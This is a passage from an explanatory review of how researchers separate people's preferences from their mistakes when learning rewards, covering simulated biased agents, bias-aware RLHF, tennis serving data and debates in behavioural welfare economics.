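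The experimental results are more encouraging than the formulas. Some simulated people crossed grids while underestimating the chance of slipping or giving too little weight to later rewards. Others played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with a poor understanding of its controls or too little practice. In each case, the error in the learned reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the choice model.

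Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. They trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This is the only test of misspecification in this section that uses real people's behaviour, but it is a fairly easy one because each step brought the assumed model closer to the correct one, whereas a researcher improving a psychological theory might fix one error and introduce another.

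The two groups' results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, while Hong and colleagues' experiments infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate also object that several reward functions usually fit equally well, and that the distance between parameters can be misleading. Doubling every reward changes the parameters but no preferences, while reversing the sign of every reward when all are very small barely changes the parameters but reverses every preference. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. Their results support using an approximate choice model when a few numbers describe what the person wants, but are weaker evidence for using one to learn a rich reward function from scratch.

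### Biased people can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many biases by simulating people who have them. Simulation gave them the true reward function, which nobody knows for a real person. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a rational person:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases:

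| Part changed | Simulated person |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Chooses noisily |
| The probabilities P | Overestimates their control over events, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| The reward r | Is less sensitive to large amounts, and may weigh losses more than gains |
| The sum of present and future reward | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| The discounting | Plans only a few steps ahead, or gives later rewards too little weight |

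The first tests used 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. After watching up to 30 actions, the observer gave each reward function a probability. The score was the log-loss on the true reward function, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

When the observer treated biased people as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Suppose a distant prize is equally likely to be large or small, and a short-sighted person takes a nearby prize in either case. Their choice gives no information about the distant prize. But an observer who assumes softmax choice might expect people to take the nearby prize 5% of the time if the distant one is large and 95% of the time if it is small. When the person takes the nearby prize, the observer becomes 95% sure that the distant one is small. This is wrong half the time, so the observer's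 average log-loss is 1.52, compared with 0.69 if it had kept its original estimate of 50%.

The observer doesn't need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength gave better results than assuming softmax. When people were short-sighted, assuming even the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming softmax.

An observer who knows exactly what bias a person has can learn more from them than from a rational person. This happens when the bias makes people with different rewards behave differently. In one simulation, an observer watched a driver who had to merge into traffic and tried to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about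 speed, and merged otherwise.

| Steps planned ahead | Log-loss | Information gained | Similarity of fitted and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Guessing among four reward functions gives a log-loss of ln 4 = 1.386. The observer's log-loss was close to that for the driver who planned furthest ahead, so it learned almost nothing from that driver. It gained about ln 2 = 0.693 of information from the most short-sighted driver, enough to narrow four possibilities to two. The last column comes from a second inference method, where 1 is a perfect match.

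In the random environments, every bias except the one that changes the reward made people's choices more informative than a rational person's at one or more strengths. Noise helps because a rational person's choices show only which option is better, while a softmax chooser's also show by how much. But many strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, and the advantage depends on modelling the bias precisely. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when showing a robot what they want. They didn't test this or any of their other findings on real people.

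### Comparisons that train AI assistants

The same problem affects AI assistants, which developers train partly on annotators' choices between pairs of responses. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to give the preferred responses higher scores, and the assistant then learns to produce responses that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

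Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe this kind of comparison as softmax choice from a set of two. Solving the two-option formula for the probability gives the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_A − r_B)))

Unlike the robot in the peanut example, the researcher has the advantage of knowing which options the annotator saw. But the formula has no term for bias, so if 75% of annotators prefer a wrong answer, the fitted reward favours that answer by ln 3 / β. Changing β changes only the size of this gap, so the wrong answer still gets the higher reward.

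Letting β vary between comparisons can change the sign. Earlier work, such as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), fitted β for different types of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published in May, set it separately for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the annotator's choice. Then

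β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets β = 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets β = 0.02. At the start of training, the first affects the reward model about 55 times as much as the second. One sound judgement can therefore outweigh three biased ones, if the judge recognises them.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. A classic question of this kind describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. One set, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, and the other, BRU, has 205 covering eight.

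Horter and colleagues paired correct or less biased answers with biased ones, and marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. They used no human annotators. The table shows how often language models gave the better answer after training on these labels.

| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the comparisons | 42.4% | 40.9% |
| Fixed or random β | about 2% | 9–10% |
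| β set for each comparison | 67.6% | 49.2% |

With a fixed β, the language model learned to give the biased answer almost every time, although only 75% of the labels favoured it, because maximising expected reward doesn't reproduce the proportions in the labels. Setting β for each comparison gave much better results on CogBias than no training. The improvement on BRU was not statistically significant, since the test set had only 21 questions. When biased labels outnumbered sound ones five to one, setting β for each comparison still reached 53.5% on CogBias, compared with 1.8% for a fixed β.

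The improvement depends heavily on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases in CogBias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the judge systematically picked the wrong answer as biased, and they chose k and t using examples with known answers. The method therefore still needs normative assumptions, which it takes from the judge and the labelled examples. Getting them this way is easier for questions about probability than for questions of taste.

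In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (April 2026), Oprea and Bâra used real human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 pairs of responses for training and 8,550 for testing. They first trained ten existing language models to predict which response people had preferred. They then gave each model four extra features: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt in meaning.

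ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen preferred response scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ten models had ROC-AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74 without the features and between 0.66 and 0.84 with them. The best model also ranked the preferred response first in 83% of pairs, up from 72%. Toxicity was the most useful single feature, raising the best model's ROC-AUC to 0.80.

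Oprea and Bâra call their model "bias-aware", but it doesn't model annotators' errors or correct for them. In a separate check for biases in the data, they found only small differences between preferred and rejected responses. Preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and refusals were about equally common in both. Since the features differ so little on their own, Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement to how the features combine with each other and with the text.

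The model is still trained to predict what annotators chose. If annotators prefer long answers because they look thorough, a model that uses length will predict their choices better and reproduce their bias more closely. A developer could remove the effect of length from the scores, but would first have to decide whether people want longer answers or are only impressed by them.

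## Which extra evidence or assumptions make the separation possible?

Researchers can separate preferences from errors when they know something about either. In some tasks the goal is obvious, so any behaviour that the goal doesn't explain must come from false beliefs or biases. In others, researchers assume that people are close to rational, observe them in more than one environment, or look at decisions where avoiding one kind of mistake means risking another. Each approach relies on an assumption that the behaviour can't confirm.

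### Tasks with a known goal

Professional tennis players want to win the games they serve. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) uses this to infer what leading players believe about their own serves. Its model gives the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The unknowns are the server's beliefs, for each direction (left, right or at the receiver's body), about how likely the serve is to land in and how likely the server is to win the point if it does.

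Anderson and colleagues used records of 1,050 to 2,372 serves for each of ten pairings of top tennis players. They estimated the real probabilities of the outcomes from these records. They then looked for probabilities that would make the server's choices of direction close to optimal, and interpreted those as the server's beliefs. These beliefs differed from the real probabilities. Assuming Rafael Nadal planned each service game against Roger Federer through to the end, the fitted beliefs implied that he would win 64% of those games, but the actual figure was 79%.

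Servers may also fail to plan far enough ahead. For nine of the ten pairings, a model in which the server thinks only about the current point fitted better than one with full planning. But this short-sightedness makes little difference to how many games they win. With the correct probabilities, Nadal would win about 92% of his service games against Novak Djokovic whether he planned one point at a time or the whole game. In reality he won 71%. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute the lost games mainly to wrong beliefs.

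A gain of 21 percentage points seems suspiciously large for one of the best players in history. Part of it comes from the scoring system, since raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%. The calculation also assumes that the receiver never adapts. And choosing the direction that looks best in noisy estimates exaggerates the gain. Anderson and colleagues checked for this with 500 random variations of the estimates, and the gains remained, but they centred the variations on the same estimates they had used to choose the strategy.

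Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, using data on nearly half a million serves. In equilibrium, every serve direction should win equally often, because receivers would guard against a better one. Men's results came very close to this. Anderson and colleagues found unequal chances of winning the point in nine of ten pairings when their model let each serve depend on the directions of earlier ones, but in only two when it did not.

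The inferred beliefs also depend on the assumed goal. If a server is saving energy for the next set or protecting a sore shoulder, and the assumed goal leaves this out, the model will attribute the resulting choices to false beliefs about the serve.

### Carrying a bias to a new task

Knowing someone's goal in one task helps us infer their goal in another only if they make the same kinds of mistakes in both. For example, if Nadal plans one step at a time in tennis, he might do the same when shopping, but his beliefs about Federer's backhand won't help explain what he buys.

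Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn such habits without naming any bias in advance. Their choice model is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The first of their two algorithms has two steps:

1. Take tasks where the person's reward function is known, and adjust the network until its policies match the person's behaviour.
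2. Freeze the network. In each new task, adjust the reward function until the network's policy matches the behaviour there.

The test used simulated people crossing 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind of person was rational and five were biased: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two others, one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would lead. Each kind also had a noisy version. The algorithm trained on 7,000 grids with known rewards and had to infer the rewards in another 1,000.

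The method assumes that people plan the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different rules of thumb for different kinds of problems.

### A starting guess near rationality

Researchers often don't know the person's goal in any task, so Shah and colleagues' second algorithm assumes instead that people are close to rational. It first trains a network to imitate a simulated rational planner and uses it to make a first guess at the rewards. Then it adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Without that starting point, the method could just as easily settle on the reward function with its sign flipped.

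The table shows the reward, as a share of the maximum, that a program would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function. Each figure is an average over six kinds of simulated person.

| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan rationally, then frozen | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to plan with softmax noise, then frozen | 75% | 85% |
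| First algorithm (some known rewards) | 87% | 92% |
| Second algorithm (rational start) | 87% | 86% |
| Second algorithm without the rational start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact rational planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

Both algorithms do better on average than either fixed assumption, mostly because they work whether or not people's behavior is noisy. But when it isn't noisy, an exact planner that ignores people's biases does best. The network only approximates good planning, and in this case the approximation does more harm than learning the bias does good. Shah and colleagues conclude that programs will need a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what psychologists already know about biases.

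The test is fairly easy for methods that ignore bias, because a program can score well once it has located the best square. Even a biased person reveals that location by eventually reaching the square, whatever route they take.

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted a rational person's moves after the walls had changed. The second algorithm without its rational start was the most accurate, at 72%. With the rational start it reached 64%, and the exact planner reached 26%. Several moves are often equally good, which keeps accuracy down. Choosing the method with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing one with a nearly worthless reward function. That method's reward score was the same 2.6% for all twelve kinds of person, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore the reward function, as in the "indifferent" decomposition.

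Starting from the assumption that people are rational is likely to fail for those who usually act against their own goals. Under that assumption, someone who eats crisps on most evenings and regrets it looks like someone who loves crisps.

### Changed circumstances

A third approach is to see how people respond when their situation changes. The example of the person who either goes to bed early or stays up each evening shows why this helps. An observer sees two probabilities, the chance that the person goes to bed early when rested and the chance when tired. Nine numbers are unknown: four rewards, one for each action in each state; four beliefs about the chance of waking rested, one for each action in each state; and the discount factor.

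Researchers usually remove five of the unknowns by assuming that the person's beliefs are correct and that the discount factor is known, here 0.5. Adding the same amount to all four rewards changes nothing, so three gaps remain. Write d₁ for the immediate gain from an early night when rested, d₂ for the same gain when tired, and g for how much more it is worth to wake up rested than tired. In ordinary weeks the person has an early night 73% of the time in both states, which is a log-odds of 1:

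d₁ + 0.5 × g = 1

d₂ + 0.5 × g = 1

These are two equations with three unknowns. On holiday the person wakes up rested either way, so g drops out, and early nights fall to 27%:

d₁ = −1

d₂ = −1

Now g must be 4, and one equation is left over as a check. This is a small case of Cao and colleagues' result about two environments.

The environments have to differ a lot for this to work well in practice. Suppose the second environment, instead of a holiday, is a week when a late night leaves the person tired 90% of the time rather than always. The share of early nights then falls only from 73% to 69%. An error of 2 percentage points in one of those figures would change the estimate of g by about 2, half its true value. With the holiday, the same error changes it by about 0.2. Rawat and Rust cite a general version of this result, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2024.

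The rewards also have to stay the same. If staying up is worth an extra point on holiday because friends are visiting, the researcher will estimate g at 6 instead of 4 and overestimate how much the person values rest.

Comparing people who plan over different horizons can provide similar evidence. Someone who thought only about tonight would have an early night 27% of the time even in an ordinary week, and that rate would reveal d₁ and d₂ without a holiday. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Yao and colleagues (2024) that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify the discount factor as well as the rewards. The comparison would mislead if short-sighted people also wanted different things from people who plan further ahead.

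These proofs take the choice model as given, so they don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. All four equations would still hold under the sign-flipped decomposition.

### An action whose reward is known

Econometricians often have data from only one environment, so they fix the reward of one action in each state. In a problem with two states and two actions, this leaves two unknown rewards, and the two observed choice probabilities are just enough to determine them.

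The choice of fixed values affects the model's predictions. The true rewards for staying up were 5 when rested and 1 when tired. A researcher who assumes those values gets g = 4 and correctly predicts 27% early nights on holiday. A researcher who sets both to zero gets g = 0 and d₁ = d₂ = 1, and predicts 73%. Both models fit ordinary weeks perfectly. Setting both values to zero means assuming that a late night is just as enjoyable when tired as when rested.

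The device is more convincing when an action really ends the sequence of choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can stop, and the model assigns stopping a reward of zero, with no further rewards afterwards. Lee and colleagues then used the fitted rewards to compare ways of charging for chapters, such as letting readers wait for free access.

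Such forecasts have some experimental support. According to Rawat and Rust, both Lee and colleagues and an earlier study by Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a model to the control group in a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is a much harder test than predicting more choices under the old conditions but, like any test of prediction, it can't distinguish a habit from a preference.

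### Decisions under uncertainty

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove that decisions in unclear cases reveal people's preferences. For example, when emergency room doctors are unsure whether patients are having heart attacks, their decisions about whom to treat show how they weigh a missed heart attack against needless treatment. If the diagnosis were always obvious, every competent doctor would make the same decisions, and an observer would learn nothing about how a doctor weighs the two errors.

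Give needless treatment a cost of c and a missed heart attack a cost of 1 − c. If the patient's records imply a probability q of a heart attack, the expected costs are:

Treat: c × (1 − q)

Don't treat: (1 − c) × q

Treating is better when the risk q is at least c, so c equals the lowest risk at which the doctor treats. If that lowest risk is 10%, the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment.

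To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, an observer needs about

ln(2 / δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738. If every case is clear, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

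The method can also handle some systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can recalculate each patient's risk from those two measurements and look for the point where the doctor starts to treat. The formula for the number of decisions needed stays the same. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, halving the error takes roughly four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. This case also requires a technical condition, and Laidlaw and Russell give an example where c can't be identified without it.

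If the observer assumes only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones, c remains uncertain even with unlimited data. The observer has to specify how the doctor falls short. Any method that relies on people being "close to rational" may have the same problem.

The observer also needs to know each patient's true risk and to assume that the doctor judges risk correctly from the information they use. A doctor who treats patients with a risk of 10% or more could have c = 0.1. But a doctor who mentally doubles every risk and has c = 0.2 would treat the same patients, even though they consider a missed heart attack only four times as bad as needless treatment. Laidlaw and Russell leave such distortions of probability, which prospect theory describes, to future work.

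### Separating goals from beliefs

False beliefs are easier to handle when people judge outcomes as well as actions. Developers sometimes show people two short clips of a robot and ask which they prefer. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people score each clip by adding the reward earned during the clip to their own estimate of the reward that will follow.

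A robot stands on the second square from the left in a row of seven, and there is a treasure on the right-hand end. The treasure is worth 10 points, and each step subtracts 1 point. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. One viewer knows there is a wall at each end, while another believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

| | Cost so far | Expected to follow: knows about the wall | Total | Expected to follow: thinks the row wraps round | Total |
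|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −1 | 4 | 3 | 9 | **8** |
| Clip B | −2 | 7 | **5** | 7 | 5 |

The two viewers want the same thing but choose different clips. A program that counted only the reward during each clip couldn't explain why the first viewer prefers the clip with less reward. A program that assumed viewers have correct beliefs about the walls would infer from the second viewer's choice that walking into the left-hand wall gives a large reward.

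Marklund and Van Roy's method fits two functions at once, one for the reward and one for what the viewer expects to follow a clip. When the two clips being compared end in the same place, the expectations are equal and cancel out, so the choice depends only on the reward. Choices between clips that end in different places then reveal the expectations.

The fitted reward function provably ranks long-run outcomes as the viewer would, however wrong the viewer is about the environment. The proof assumes that some reward function describes the viewer's long-run preferences, that the viewer's choices between clips match their preferences between the futures they imagine, and that they expect the effect of any clip to fade eventually.

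In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, two viewers had the same goal, but one believed the robot could pass through the walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It took roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future influenced choices more, and faster when the two clips being compared always ended in the same place.

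The separation depends on people judging clips the way the method assumes. If viewers instead compare each move with the best one they can think of, and are wrong about which move is best, the method builds their false belief into the reward. It would do the same with a viewer's preference for clips that look impressive. The method also assumes that viewers see everything that matters, but a real robot might hide a mistake off camera. Marklund and Van Roy tested the method only on simulated viewers.

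### Predictions that don't need the full reward

A forecaster can make a prediction about a new situation without knowing which reward function is correct if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same prediction.

Suppose an employer starts paying the person in the earlier example for early nights, and each payment is worth half a point. The table compares the true rewards with the log-probability reward, which fits ordinary weeks equally well.

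| Early nights | Points for rest and fun | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 73% | 73% |
| Ordinary weeks with the payment | 82% | 82% |
| Holiday | 27% | 73% |

The two reward functions differ only by a shaping term, which has no effect on choices as long as each action still leads to the same place. The payment doesn't change where actions lead, so the two functions make the same predictions, but the holiday does, so their predictions can differ. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), that identify wider classes of predictions that hold even when the full reward function is unknown.

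The two functions even agree on how much better off the payment makes the person, if softmax is the right choice model and the randomness reflects unseen reasons instead of mistakes. But the researcher has to know that the payment is worth half a point, which requires data in which payments varied or an assumption about how people value money.

A payment can also help determine the sign of the reward function, which a second environment can't do. If the person's true rewards were the negative of those in the first column and they tended to choose the worse action, paying for early nights would reduce the frequency of early nights to 62%. An increase to 82% would rule this out, provided that the person wants money and pursues it in the same way as everything else. The second condition matters because someone who pursued money sensibly but tended to act against their other rewards would also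 have early nights 82% of the time.

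## Who decides which choices are mistakes, and is there a true preference beneath them?

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment in which one group of students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The median student valued the mug at $3.12. Another group received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it at each of the same prices. Their median was $7.12. Students in both groups went home with either a mug or money, so the change of wording is hardly a good reason to value the mug more than twice as highly. But Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

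A program that trades on a student's behalf has to use some valuation. Some economists would model the bias and subtract it, while others would rank only the options that people choose consistently. Another proposal is to ask people which choices they stand by. Some critics doubt that a true valuation exists.

### Modelling the distortion

In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) start from the set of preference orderings that one person displays in different circumstances. They assume that the person has a single underlying ordering, which reflects what is good for them, and that irrelevant details distort it. The researcher supplies a distortion function, which lists every ordering that a person with a given underlying ordering might display. An underlying ordering is a candidate if its list includes every ordering the researcher observed.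 If there are no candidates, the researcher rejects the distortion function. A distortion function is a choice model that specifies which behaviour is possible but not how likely it is.

Their main example uses satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose a canteen counter holds apples, biscuits and cake, in that order. A customer walks along it and takes the first snack that is good enough, or goes back for the best one if none is. What counts as good enough varies from day to day.

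The canteen sometimes runs out of some items, so a researcher can see what the customer takes from different selections. On Mondays the customer takes cake if there is any, and otherwise an apple. On Fridays the customer takes an apple if there is one, and otherwise cake. On both days the customer takes a biscuit only if there is no cake or apple.

Monday's choices show the underlying ordering. The customer walked past the apples to get to the cake, so an apple wasn't good enough that day. The cake was either good enough or the best option available, and in both cases it is better than an apple. When there was no cake, the customer walked past the biscuits too and went back for an apple, so an apple is better than a biscuit. On Friday an apple was good enough, so the customer never got as far as the cake, and that day's choices don't show which of the two the customer prefers.

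Of the six possible underlying orderings, only cake, apple, biscuit can produce both days' choices. If the customer had also preferred biscuits to apples and apples to cake on Wednesdays, no ordering would have fitted, and the data would have ruled out satisficing. The data rule out a customer who takes the last snack instead of turning back when nothing is good enough, because that customer would have taken a biscuit on Mondays when there was no cake.

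The conclusion also depends on where the customer starts. If the customer enters at the other end of the counter and reaches the cake first, Friday becomes the informative day, because the customer walks past the cake to get an apple. The only ordering that fits is then apple, cake, biscuit. The same records therefore support opposite advice, and a researcher who doesn't know which door the customer uses has to keep both candidates.

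### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options without a theory of what distorts choices. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, a criterion they call unambiguous choice. Any criterion that ranked more pairs would sometimes overrule a choice. For the canteen customer, unambiguous choice ranks apples and cake above biscuits but does not rank apples against cake.

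Rubinstein and Salant give two more examples of the contrast. In one, a person ranks three political parties Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another. If people's only mistake is to swap two parties that are next to each other in their true ranking, the true ranking must be Centre, Left, Right, which this person never gave.

In the other, a person ranks four options as C, B, A, D and later as D, B, A, C. The assumption is that anyone who reverses two options far apart in the true ranking also reverses everything between them. Suppose the true ranking were C, B, A, D. The later answer puts D above B, and A lies between those two, so A should also have moved above B, but it didn't. Every other ranking with B above A also conflicts with one of the answers. A must therefore be better than B, although the person put B above A both times.

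| Example | Assumed distortion | Rubinstein and Salant | Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | Satisficing, apples first | Cake, apple, biscuit | Biscuit last, rest open |
| Snacks | Satisficing, cake first | Apple, cake, biscuit | Biscuit last, rest open |
| Snacks | Satisficing, from either end | Biscuit last, rest open | Biscuit last, rest open |
| Parties | Neighbours swap | Centre, Left, Right | Centre above Right, rest open |
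| Four options | Large mistakes include smaller ones | A above B, rest open | B above A, rest open |

All the extra detail in the third column comes from the assumptions in the second. When the researcher doesn't know where the customer starts, the two methods leave the same pair of snacks undecided. The last row shows only that the methods can disagree, since Rubinstein and Salant give no evidence that people make mistakes in this way.

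Large datasets create a different problem for Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, because a single contrary choice leaves a pair of options unranked. The ranking can therefore only get less complete as choices accumulate. Someone who picks the better of two options 99% of the time has a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row, but only a 0.004% chance of doing so 1,000 times in a row. If people choose according to a softmax rule, every pair eventually ends up unranked. A modeller could ignore rare reversals, but would need an assumption about noise to decide how rare they must be.

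The ranking can also be circular. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each choice is unambiguous until the person chooses from all three together. Ferreira notes in *Which choices merit deference?* that to avoid circles, researchers must observe choices from at least every pair and trio of options, which they can rarely do.

Bernheim and Rangel let researchers rank more pairs by discarding suspect choices, such as those made when a person wasn't paying attention or misused the available information. For a student who holds both median valuations of the mug, the criterion ranks the mug above $3 and below $8 but doesn't rank it against $5. Ranking it against $5 would require discarding either the buying choices or the selling choices, and there is no obvious lapse of attention in either.

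### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues call these methods "preference purification", the attempt to recover what someone would have chosen without errors in reasoning. In one version they discuss, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to those answers, replaces the fitted loss aversion and probability weights with the values that expected utility theory implies, and chooses the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest. The earlier example of a coin flip for $100 used the same kind of correction.

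The correction makes sense only if the patient has consistent preferences that loss aversion and probability weighting conceal. Infante and colleagues describe this as picturing a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do, and that economists who use this picture never describe a mental process that would produce consistent preferences. If a customer takes whichever snack is at the front, attention explains why they choose cake one day and fruit another, without assuming that it interfered with a settled preference.

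Infante and colleagues see no reason to assume that slow, deliberate thinking, which Kahneman calls System 2, can rank every option without help, as it would have to if it were the inner agent. Deliberate thinking evolved later than the fast, automatic kind and often just helps when automatic thinking runs into difficulty.

In one thought experiment, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe, but with unlimited knowledge, attention, reasoning power and self-control. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake would be, but may still find no single right way to weigh health against enjoyment. In that case, choosing the more prominent snack breaks no rule of reasoning. If rationality did require a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and that invented preference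 would not be evidence of what Joe wants.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. For example, energy companies sometimes sell exactly the same electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Price ranks these tariffs regardless of how anyone sees them, but there is no such ranking for cake and fruit.

The argument shows that a modeller can't assume people have an underlying preference between every pair of options, and that choices which fit a model with such a preference may fit a model without one just as well. It doesn't show that people have no underlying preferences, since the satisficing customer uses one every time nothing on the counter is good enough.

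### Desires that leave some questions open

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with much of this criticism. If hidden consistent preferences are supposed to be actual states of mind, then everyone who makes inconsistent choices is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are what the person would prefer under ideal conditions, they may not reflect the person's own view. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that is no reason to take books away from someone with less knowledge.

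Thoma proposes starting from people's desires for the attributes of options, such as taste, health and low cost. People combine these desires into a preference only when they have to choose, and the desires may be too imprecise to allow just one way of combining them. The table gives the canteen snacks made-up scores for taste and health and combines them with two different weights.

| | Taste | Health | Total if taste counts for 65% | Total if taste counts for 50% |
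|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 5 | 6 | 5.35 | **5.5** |
| Biscuit | 4 | 1 | 2.95 | 2.5 |
| Cake | 8 | 2 | **5.9** | 5.0 |

A 65% weight on taste gives the customer Monday's ordering, and a 50% weight gives Friday's. This customer compares all the snacks every day and never settles for one that is merely good enough. If the customer accepts both weights, neither day's choice is a mistake.

On this view, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion no longer has to assume a rational agent inside the person. The biscuit ranks last because it is worse on both taste and health, however much weight each gets. Apples and cake stay unranked because the customer's desires don't determine how to rank them. Thoma would overrule a choice only with clear evidence that the person was mistaken about the options. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might avoid mince pies without knowing that they contain no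 meat.

Consistent choices are good evidence about desires only if the circumstances vary enough. If the cake is always at the front, a customer may take it every day, and the criterion will rank cake above apples, with no conflicting choices to reveal a problem. The owner of the smart pantry in the first section ate whatever was within reach every evening. Millions of records from one app with a fixed layout could have the same problem.

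Thoma also worries about respect for people's judgement. Many people think that others should defer to someone's goals even when those goals are bad for that person. It isn't clear why others should stop deferring when the person is wrong about how to reach those goals.

### Asking people which choices they stand by

Ferreira proposes letting the person who made the choices decide which were mistakes. A choice counts towards the person's welfare if, when the researcher later asks, they confirm that they would want to make it again.

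In one example, Norah picks an apple to eat next week but switches to a Snickers bar when the time comes. In the experiment behind this example, 62% to 82% of people who had picked a healthy snack in advance made this switch, depending on how hungry they were. A rule that counts only consistent choices leaves the two snacks unranked. A rule that counts only deliberate choices would favour the apple, on the grounds that immediate temptation makes people impulsive. But if Norah later says she would want to pick the Snickers in both situations, Ferreira's rule favours the Snickers.

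Confirmation can also cast doubt on consistent choices. Someone who smokes every day seems to prefer smoking, and that might count as a true preference under both of the other rules. But in a 2019 report by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 52.7% of smokers said they wanted to quit. Ferreira's rule leaves open what these smokers prefer, because their actions and answers conflict. It would support offering them free medical advice but not banning cigarettes.

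Such conflicts seem to be common. Ferreira cites a survey in which 929 people considered hypothetical choices, such as between a job that allows more sleep and one that pays more. They said which option they thought they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed in 28% of 7,302 cases.

People's answers can also mislead, because they may be dishonest or depend on the wording of the question or the person's mood that day. Norah may turn down a trip to the theatre because she has a hangover, although she would love to go next week. Ferreira therefore suggests giving people relevant information, asking the question in several ways and pointing out inconsistencies before they answer.

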